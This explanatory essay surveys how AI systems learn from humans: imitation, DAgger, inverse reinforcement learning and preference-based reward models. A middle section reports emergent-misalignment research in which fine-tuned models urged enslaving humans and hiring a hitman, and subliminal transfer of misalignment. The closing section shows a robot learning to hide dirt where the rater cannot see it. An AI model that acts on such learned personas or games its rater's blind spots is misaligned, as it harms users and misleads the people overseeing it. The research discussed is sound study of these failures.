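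After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uεT, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the robot with ε = 0.01 and T = 100 has an expected extra cost of at most about 1. But if the mistake is knocking the dirt onto a white carpet, even the expert can't undo it, so u may be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

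After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the DAgger policy no longer fell off the track in the kart game. In Mario, it learned to get unstuck because the expert had labelled the positions where it got stuck. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read words one letter at a time and used each guess as a clue to the next letter. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so there were fewer compounding errors to prevent.

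DAgger requires more of the demonstrator, who must be available for every round. The lecture notes *Imitation Learning* point out that this is feasible when the demonstrator is a program in a simulator, but may be impractical when the demonstrator is a person. It can also be dangerous to let a half-trained policy drive a real car to find out where it goes wrong.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

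The εT² bound takes the error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how the error rate itself depends on the length of the task when training uses the log-probability loss. It treats each recording as a single example and considers the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in it. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, this probability is the same whether the clone or the demonstrator is in control, because both follow the same trajectory until the first departure. The calculation can then ignore the unfamiliar situations that only the clone reaches.

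They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recordings, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the maximum total reward for the task. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear in this bound, whereas the older analysis of cloning has an extra factor of T. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.015R. If the robot can earn 1 on each of 100 steps, R is 100 and the bound is 1.5.

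This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' result. A longer task provides more pairs per recording, so if a single network handles every step, its error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. If training has reduced the chance of any mistake in a 100-step task to 1%, the error rate per step is about 0.0001, and εT² is only about 1.

Foster and colleagues also tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they rescaled the rewards so that long and short tasks offered the same total reward, clones did no worse on the longer ones. Their theory implies that asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, can't improve on cloning in general under these conditions.

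However, this result holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly and the same network handles every step. The kart experiment probably broke the first condition, because its policy was a simple linear function of a shrunken image and the driver was human. The demonstrator also has to be consistent, and the table-clearing demonstrator isn't. Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is inconsistent, a task twice as long can require four times as many recordings. They accept that cloning is often unstable in practice and that asking the demonstrator again probably helps, but they think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

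### What actions leave unsaid

A cloned policy can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately while relying on something that didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings well because the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. On the road, however, the network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network has to learn from the view of the road instead, and it drives well.

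To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in standard control tasks. In the Atari game Pong, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. The clone then made better predictions on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than networks without it, but they covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had nearly twice as many collisions. So accuracy on held-back recordings, the usual test of a cloned policy, can favour a policy that performs worse.

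Robots can make similar mistakes with ordinary objects. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and succeed until somebody moves the bowl. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common case where the policy repeats its previous action. If the demonstrator tends to pause for many frames at a time, a robot that has learned to repeat its last action may never start moving.

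Recordings alone usually can't separate a cause from something that goes along with it, so somebody has to intervene. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. The developer can find it by asking the expert about situations where versions using different subsets disagree, or by letting the versions act and comparing their rewards. The researchers report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses data on where the demonstrator was looking. This should help with the dashboard light, as drivers rarely look at it when deciding to brake.

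A recording of a demonstrator's actions, even their eye movements, doesn't reveal what they are thinking. Leike and colleagues call this the problem of cognitive imitation in their reward-modelling agenda. Many demanding tasks may depend on intuition and planning that barely show in what people do. An engineer might solve a problem by remembering a similar one from years ago, but a recording would show only the solution. Demonstrators can write down their reasoning, which gives a language model more to copy, but people tend to tidy it up and leave out the false starts.

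Demonstrators also have information that the imitator lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley that this can teach language models to make things up. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a person's correct answers to factual questions. The model learns to state the facts it already has, but when it lacks a fact, it learns to produce something that looks like an answer. The person writing the answers can't easily avoid this problem, because she doesn't know which facts the model has. If she writes "I don't know" to be safe, she may teach the model to withhold facts it has.

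A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened and has narrowed the answer to 50 equally likely years. If it guesses among them, it gives the right year a probability of 0.02, so its loss on the correct answer is 3.9. If it says "I don't know" 99% of the time and guesses otherwise, that loss is 8.5. Cloning therefore favours guessing. A reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know" would favour honesty, since guessing would get −0.96 on average.

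How much this matters depends on whether the model learns a few wrong facts or a general habit of bluffing. Schulman is concerned about the habit. For short factual questions, developers could reduce the problem by testing the model first and writing "I don't know" as the answer to any question it gets wrong. This is harder for long answers that mix many facts.

### Can an imitator beat its demonstrators?

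Leike and colleagues argue that it's generally difficult to outperform humans by imitation alone, because even a perfect imitator does only as well as its source. The table-clearing clone fits this argument, since it bins the dirt 89% of the time and otherwise copies the demonstrator's lapses. But a developer can improve the clone without new recordings or a reward by having it always take its most probable action. That action is A, binning the dirt, so the average true value rises from 0.89 to 1.

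A gradual version uses a setting called temperature, τ, which controls how random a policy's choices are. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the robot's probability of using the bin rises from 0.89 to 0.987, and at τ = 0.25 it rises above 0.999.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether an agent can outperform the players it copies. They trained networks to predict the next move in games from a public chess site, using only games by players rated up to a set level. The networks never saw the rules of chess or a picture of the board. At a sampling temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the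 players it copied.

When the recordings come from many players, a low temperature works like a vote among them. If most players would find the right move and the others make different mistakes, the right move gets the most votes, even though no single player finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

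They also prove that the low temperature is necessary in this setting. A clone at τ = 1 plays like a player picked at random from the group for each move. Its expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it can't exceed the best player's. But a low temperature helps only if the most common action is a good one. If the demonstrator hid the dirt more often than she binned it, a low temperature would produce a robot that always hides it.

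This may explain why the third network failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a stronger player who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not. They found that higher-rated players' moves varied less in common positions, which is consistent with fewer of their errors canceling out.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting effect on facts about a fictional world. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a language model that had learned from 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. Real people often share misconceptions, though, and voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of them make.

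An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators by mostly copying the better one in each situation. Suppose one demonstrator always bins the dirt in kitchens but only half the time in offices, and another does the reverse. If both kinds of room are equally common, each has an average true value of 0.75. If 90% of the kitchen recordings come from the kitchen expert and 90% of the office recordings from the office expert, the clone bins the dirt 95% of the time, even at τ = 1. The clone does better because each demonstrator appears more often in recordings of the room they handle well. Abreu and colleagues show that this kind of gain requires such a connection between skill and frequency.

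They also describe a way for an imitator to answer questions that none of its sources could. One expert may know which town a person was born in, and another may know which country that town is in. A model that has learned both facts may be able to name the country where the person was born. This depends on how the model generalizes, since nobody has demonstrated the answer.

None of this means an imitator can improve without limit. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. The chess networks, rated around 1500, were still far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning and beat the leading conventional chess engine.

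### Learning more than the task

Imitators sometimes learn things from demonstrations that nobody meant to teach. In the insecure-code experiment mentioned earlier, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the response didn't mention (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They selected the questions themselves, so 20% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

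In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Because the second control used the same code, learning to write it can't fully explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the responses seem to show. A programmer who gives people dangerous code without telling them is probably malicious, and a model that acts like a malicious person will predict such code well. A teacher's request gives the code an innocent explanation.

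The same thing happened with data that contained no code. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and misaligned, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed that instruction from the data. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on them, most clearly when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. They report that other groups have produced misalignment rates of up to 40% with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports.

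Some researchers have looked for the cause inside the networks. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona". The pretraining documents that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by artificially increasing a single feature. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

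These interventions are good evidence that the features affect behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the model learned the villain character in pretraining and that fine-tuning brought it out, but it doesn't show that removing the stories would prevent the effect.

The size of the effect varies widely. Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker models, but about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code reduced alignment in two OpenAI models and two large models from the Qwen family. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), by contrast, only one of six fine-tuned models showed a significant rate, 18%. The paper attributes this to the ordinary chat that was also in its training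 data, which it says suppressed the effect. If this is right, including ordinary chat is a fairly easy precaution that helps. But the models were also small, which might account for some of the difference.

Precautions are harder to take when the data looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them.

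*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, describes a repeat of this experiment with a misaligned teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers deleted every response that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code that covers murder). Training on the remaining numbers could still make the student misaligned, so a developer can't rely on removing suspicious content from a teacher's output to prevent this.

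Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. The explanation in terms of an apparent author doesn't fit this result well, because if any reader could tell from the numbers that their author was a villain or loved owls, a different model should be able to learn from them too.

A toy network shows another way it could happen. Suppose the network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, that start at 0. The number it writes is w₁ + w₂, and its liking for owls is w₁. Training the teacher to like owls raises w₁ to 1, which also changes its number from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's number. This raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so w₁ ends at 0.5 and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. The same training would not change the student's liking for owls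 if that liking depended instead on a third weight that didn't affect the number.

Real networks are far more complicated. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear. They also note that most of the traits they tested were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Other researchers have reproduced the effect in a small Gemma model, but the most reliable results come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes that service as changing all of a model's weights, in which case LoRA can't explain the results from OpenAI's models.

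## Can the goal behind a demonstration be inferred?

A clone learns which actions a demonstrator takes, but its training doesn't separate her goal from her method. Suppose the bin is to the left of the table in every recording. A cloned robot may learn to swing its arm to the left, and would then drop the dirt on the floor in a kitchen where the bin is on the right. A robot that had learned she wanted the dirt in the bin could work out a new movement for that kitchen.

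Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the goal behind a demonstration by inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. This reverses reinforcement learning, which Leike and colleagues describe as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour.

Goals may carry over to new situations better than motions do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that a learned reward can transfer between scenarios, provided the same features describe both. If the bin was always on the left, the recordings fit both a reward for dirt in the bin, which makes sense in any room with a bin, and a reward for moving the hand to the left, which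 is no better than the clone.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) begin with a demonstrator who always acts optimally, and describe the full set of reward functions that would make her behaviour optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if it satisfies a list of inequalities, which require her action in every situation to lead to at least as much expected total reward as any other action.

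A reward of zero for everything satisfies all of these inequalities, because every action then leads to the same total. It therefore fits any behaviour. Many less trivial rewards fit too. If she always puts the dirt in the bin (A), she may value A at 1 and both the mat (B) and doing nothing (C) at 0, or she may value B at 0.9 instead.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the candidate reward under which her policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. This is correct here, but only by luck, because someone who thought the mat almost as good would have behaved the same way.

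Observing her in other circumstances can reduce the ambiguity. If we took the bin away, we would find out whether she prefers hiding the dirt to leaving it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for one standard model of behaviour, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that works through a series of tasks for a person, who gives a new demonstration whenever the agent surprises her by acting worse than she would have.

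### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

The table-clearing demonstrator uses the bin 89% of the time, does nothing 10% of the time and uses the mat 1% of the time. If all her choices were optimal, the three actions would have to be equally good, and we could learn nothing about her goal from the recordings. Researchers using IRL therefore usually assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always.

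Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of a plan grow exponentially with its reward. For a single choice, we can write this as

π(a) = e^(r(a)/τ) / Σ e^(r(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The noise level τ plays the same part as the sampling temperature of a clone. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means matching the average features of the demonstrations while assuming no further preferences.

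If we divide her probability for A by her probability for C, the sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

r(A) − r(C) = τ · log(0.89 / 0.10) = 2.19τ

In the same way, A beats B by 4.49τ. The inferred reward ranks the bin first, doing nothing second and the mat last. A robot that maximizes this reward always uses the bin, just as a clone does at a temperature near zero.

We can't infer τ from the recordings, however, because a gap of 2.19 with τ = 1 predicts exactly the same behaviour as a gap of 0.219 with τ = 0.1. The difference doesn't matter while the robot has only these three options, but it does if we add a penalty that the demonstrator never faced. If running the robot's motor carries a penalty of 1 unit, clearing the table is worth it in the first case but not in the second.

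In longer tasks, the reward is often a weighted sum of features. Ziebart and colleagues studied 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS data from over 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 features, such as the number of miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The training algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, calculates how likely each route would be, and compares the features of these predicted routes with those of the real ones. If the drivers use the interstate more than predicted, its weight goes up. Training ends when the features match.

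The weights don't depend on the destination, so a single set works for every trip. On 7,403 trips that weren't in the training data, the model's most probable route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The improvement is modest, but it shows that preferences learned from some trips can help predict others.

Matching features also makes it less important to find the true weights. If the robot and the demonstrator have the same average total for every feature, they earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert even if it never recovers her reward function. This is enough if we only want the robot to match the demonstrator's performance. The robot needs the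 right reward if it is supposed to do better than her or serve her wishes in places she has never been.

### Was she tired, or did she want to rest?

The noise formula treats the demonstrator's idleness as random error. She may have been too tired to do what she wanted, in which case a helpful robot should clear the table for her. But the recordings would be the same if she had wanted a quiet evening more than a clean table, and then a noisy robot would spoil her evening.

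Armstrong and Mindermann generalize this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her wishes into actions and includes her biases and weaknesses. The pair fits her observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so more recordings can't help.

Their first result is that any reward function fits any policy, given the right planner. The proof is very short, because we can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Here are four explanations of someone who always puts the dirt in the bin:

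| What she wants | How she chooses | What a robot serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt in the bin | Takes the best action | Use the bin |
| Dirt anywhere except the bin | Takes the worst action | Hide the dirt or leave it |
| Nothing | Does the same thing whatever she wants | Anything |
| To act exactly as she does | Takes the best action | Copy her |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favour the first explanation, although most people would choose it and might call it the simplest. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

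They argue that a program that writes out both p and R needs only a short extra instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that writes out the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the last two explanations in the table. For the fourth, it defines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

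The second explanation is the first with the sign of the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back. This change takes only a short piece of code, so a person's real goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable explanation of a real person would be more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to describe her biases in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, preferring simpler explanations favours the wrong answer, and even if they are wrong, it doesn't help distinguish a goal from its opposite.

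The theorem depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, meaning one that needs little code for steps like reversing a sign. This seems fair, because designing a language around the right explanation would require already knowing it.

A more practical reply is that people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough. For example, assuming that people usually act in their own interests would rule out the second explanation in the table. But we still couldn't tell whether the demonstrator was tired or wanted to rest, because either is normal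 for a sensible person. To decide between these, we might need to assume something about yawning, or believe her when she says she meant to clear the table.

### How accurate must the model of a person be?

An IRL algorithm has to assume some planner, usually a perfect one or one that makes random errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard assumptions are well known to be wrong in most applications. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how much wrong assumptions can reduce the accuracy of the inferred reward. They count an inferred reward as accurate if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

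A wrong noise level is harmless by this standard, as it was for the three actions at the table, but even a tiny error in the discount factor can be harmful. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a person discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9 per day. It might infer a reward function that subtracts 90 points for starting the washing machine and adds 100 for emptying it, which always happens the next day. At γ = 0.9 these amounts cancel, because 0.9 × 100 = 90, so they don't affect the predicted behaviour and no recording can rule them out. If the person's real discount factor is 0.91 and a robot plans with that figure, each run is worth 0.91 × 100 − 90 = 1 point, so the robot may run the machine all week with nothing in it.

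Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the environment responds to actions. Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. Suppose the demonstrator used the bin 50.1% of the time and otherwise did nothing. Under the noise formula, this implies that she prefers using the bin, but an estimate of 49.9% would imply that she prefers doing nothing. If her choices are very noisy, even this small difference could reflect a strong preference.

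An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that such errors can be catastrophic. In a thousand recordings, the table-clearing demonstrator does nothing about 100 times. If the bin was full for 50 of those, we should leave those 50 out when comparing A with C, which raises the gap between the two from 2.19τ to 2.88τ. An algorithm that ignored the full bin would underestimate how much she cares about the dirt.

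These worst-case theorems show that an algorithm can't guarantee a good answer when its model of the person is slightly wrong, but they don't show that it will usually give a bad one. An algorithm that favored small rewards would probably leave out the washing machine. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, but the limits must not exclude the true reward. They recommend using IRL cautiously and checking what it has learned.

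### Teaching on purpose

Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing her own goals. Leike and colleagues point out that this can be an inefficient way to communicate those goals. Telling a robot to make coffee every morning at 8 is much easier than making it yourself for several days while the robot watches. The robot also shouldn't adopt her goals as its own. If she likes to lie down after lunch, it should let her rest rather than lie down itself.

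In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both start with the same prior, which gives the probability of each reward function the person might have. Only the person then learns which one is hers, but both act to maximize her reward. The robot therefore benefits from finding out what she wants, and she has to balance getting the job done against showing the robot how she wants it done.

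Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she wants the dirt in the bin or just wants the table to look clean. Someone with the first goal uses the bin 90% of the time, and someone with the second uses it 30% of the time. If the robot sees her use the bin once, the probability of the first goal rises from 50% to 75%. If they both understand that she is teaching and will use the bin only if she cares where the dirt goes, a single demonstration makes the robot certain she has the first goal. But if the robot mistakes an ordinary demonstration for a lesson, it becomes certain when it should be only 75% confident.

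Leike and colleagues have two objections to CIRL. The first is that it replaces the problem of writing a reward function with that of writing a prior over reward functions. If the prior assigns zero probability to the goal of keeping quiet while the baby sleeps, no demonstration can teach the agent that goal.

Their second objection is that the best solution to the game isn't realistic, because nobody can prescribe exactly how a person should interact with a robot. If the person could observe her own reward function, an efficient strategy would be to send it straight to the robot, which could then use ordinary reinforcement learning. The problem is hard because people aren't fully aware of their own preferences.

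These objections are stronger against CIRL as a training method than as a description of the problem. Leike and colleagues themselves credit CIRL with the insights that an agent can usefully pursue a reward it can't observe and that finding efficient ways to communicate intentions is a central part of alignment. Both insights also motivate their own approach.

### Recent methods and language models

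According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most popular form of IRL at the time was maximum causal entropy, a refinement of Ziebart and colleagues' method. Methods of this kind can be difficult to run because many of them repeatedly solve a planning problem during training or train two networks against each other. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, reduce the task to standard supervised learning.

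For the single choice at the table, classification is enough. A network that predicts the demonstrator's actions, as a clone does, gives probabilities of 0.89 and 0.10, and their logarithms differ by 2.19. In longer tasks, an action may be attractive because of what it makes possible later, so the method also has to separate the action's immediate reward from its future value. Classification makes IRL easier to use with modern networks, but the method still assumes that people make random errors, so it can't distinguish tiredness from a wish to rest.

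Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, apply a similar model to language. The writer of a response y to a prompt x starts from a default policy π₀ that shifts towards responses with higher rewards:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how strongly the writer sticks to the default. The inferred reward now depends on what we take the default to be. If the table-clearing demonstrator used the bin half the time out of habit, and each of the other actions a quarter of the time, the gap in inferred reward between A and C would be 1.49β, because habit explains part of her preference for the bin. With no habit favouring any action, the gap would be 2.19β.

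Zeng and colleagues describe IRL as a strong alternative to supervised fine-tuning, even when developers have only a fixed set of demonstrations. They cite experiments in which IRL kept a language model's responses diverse while maximizing performance on the task. IRL also produces a reward function, which fine-tuning doesn't.

Language avoids one of the problems that Skalse and Abate identified. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so an algorithm can't be wrong about how the environment responds. But the set of options is a bigger problem than it was at the table, because the formula requires a complete list of the responses the writer could have given. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The writer's biases also remain a problem. She may have written a short answer because she thinks short answers are better, or because she had many more to write and little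 time.

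## What does human judgement of behaviour add, and how does it fail?

An algorithm that learns from a person's comparison of two behaviours doesn't need a list of everything else she could have done, because she chooses only between the two she is shown. Inferring a goal from demonstrations often requires such a list. Comparisons also let people teach things they can't do. Most people can recognize a backflip, but few could demonstrate one with a one-legged robot, and it is hard to write a formula that scores it.

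*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed comparisons for tasks of this kind. One example is a robot that cleans a table, where a simple reward based on its sensors would often invite reward hacking. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's. A person could also give the rewards directly, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch it all. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a reward model on a small number of human judgements and use it to score the rest of the agent's behaviour.

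### How comparisons become a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more from the current reward model.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person. She says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the judgements collected so far, and the policy then learns from the updated version.

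The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Single frames were an inefficient use of people's time, because people need a moment to work out what they are looking at. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the reward model and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

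To turn judgements into rewards, they use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R̂(σ) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = e^R̂(σ₁) / ( e^R̂(σ₁) + e^R̂(σ₂) )

Only the difference between the two sums matters. If people prefer clip 1 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split means a difference of 0, and a 95% preference means ln 19, or about 2.94. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

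Training minimizes −log P for the clip the person chose, the same kind of loss as in behavioural cloning. When the predicted preference for one clip is 80%, the loss is 0.22 if she picks that clip and 1.61 if she picks the other. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that she answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. An 80% preference then implies a larger difference in predicted reward, ln 5 or 1.61, because random answers account for part of the remaining 20%.

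Comparisons between clips don't fully determine the reward. If the clips are equally long, adding 10 to the reward for every step doesn't change any predicted preference. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward is unique only if we already know the reward for some reference action. The unknown constant doesn't matter if every attempt takes equally long, but if the robot can finish early, a large positive constant rewards it for taking longer.

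Zeng and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes a person perceives the reward of each option with some random error, then picks the one whose reward seems higher. Random errors average out over many judgements, but a systematic error, such as never noticing a lump under a mat, becomes part of the learned reward. The person's preferences must also be transitive. If she prefers a neat robot to a fast one, a fast one to a quiet one and a quiet one to a neat one, no reward function can represent her preferences.

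### What a few hours of judgement could teach

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human judgements performed nearly as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

They repeated the experiment, replacing the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of its choices did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to a reward, so the agent got useful signals earlier. On one walking task, people taught the robot better than the program did, apparently because they were instructed to prefer clips in which it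 stood upright.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human judgements per game, the agents improved substantially on most. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

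The more important test was on behaviour that had no score. The one-legged robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 judgements made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 judgements, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from 1,300. This evidence is weaker because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos.

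People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing. They concluded that saving more human time would bring diminishing returns because the two costs were already similar.

### Judging results instead of choosing actions

Leike and colleagues built their research agenda on this method. As described earlier, they assume that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. If the second assumption holds, feedback moves the credit assignment problem from the user to the agent. A demonstrator has to solve that problem, as does a teacher who rates each action by how much it improves the agent's prospects, but someone who judges results can leave it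 to reinforcement learning.

A separate reward model also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the robot leaves dirt on the table, its owner can check whether the reward model scores a dirty table too highly or whether the policy has failed to find the high-scoring behaviour.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge problems with the first assumption. Neural networks make poor predictions about situations unlike their training data, and people can craft inputs that fool them. Scale might help. An agent that has already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation may need little feedback to connect them with what its user wants, but one that generalizes differently from people may need a lot.

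The second assumption clearly fails for some tasks. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, which is too technical for most people to assess, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects take a long time to appear. The assumption can also fail on simple tasks, such as clearing a table.

Suppose the rater at the camera prefers the bin (A) to doing nothing (C) 95% of the time, prefers the mat (B) to doing nothing just as often, and splits evenly between the bin and the mat. If we set the reward for C to 0, A and B both get a reward of 2.94. Subtracting effort penalties of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B leaves 2.64 and 2.84, so the robot learns to hide the dirt. More comparisons would only measure the rater's even split more precisely.

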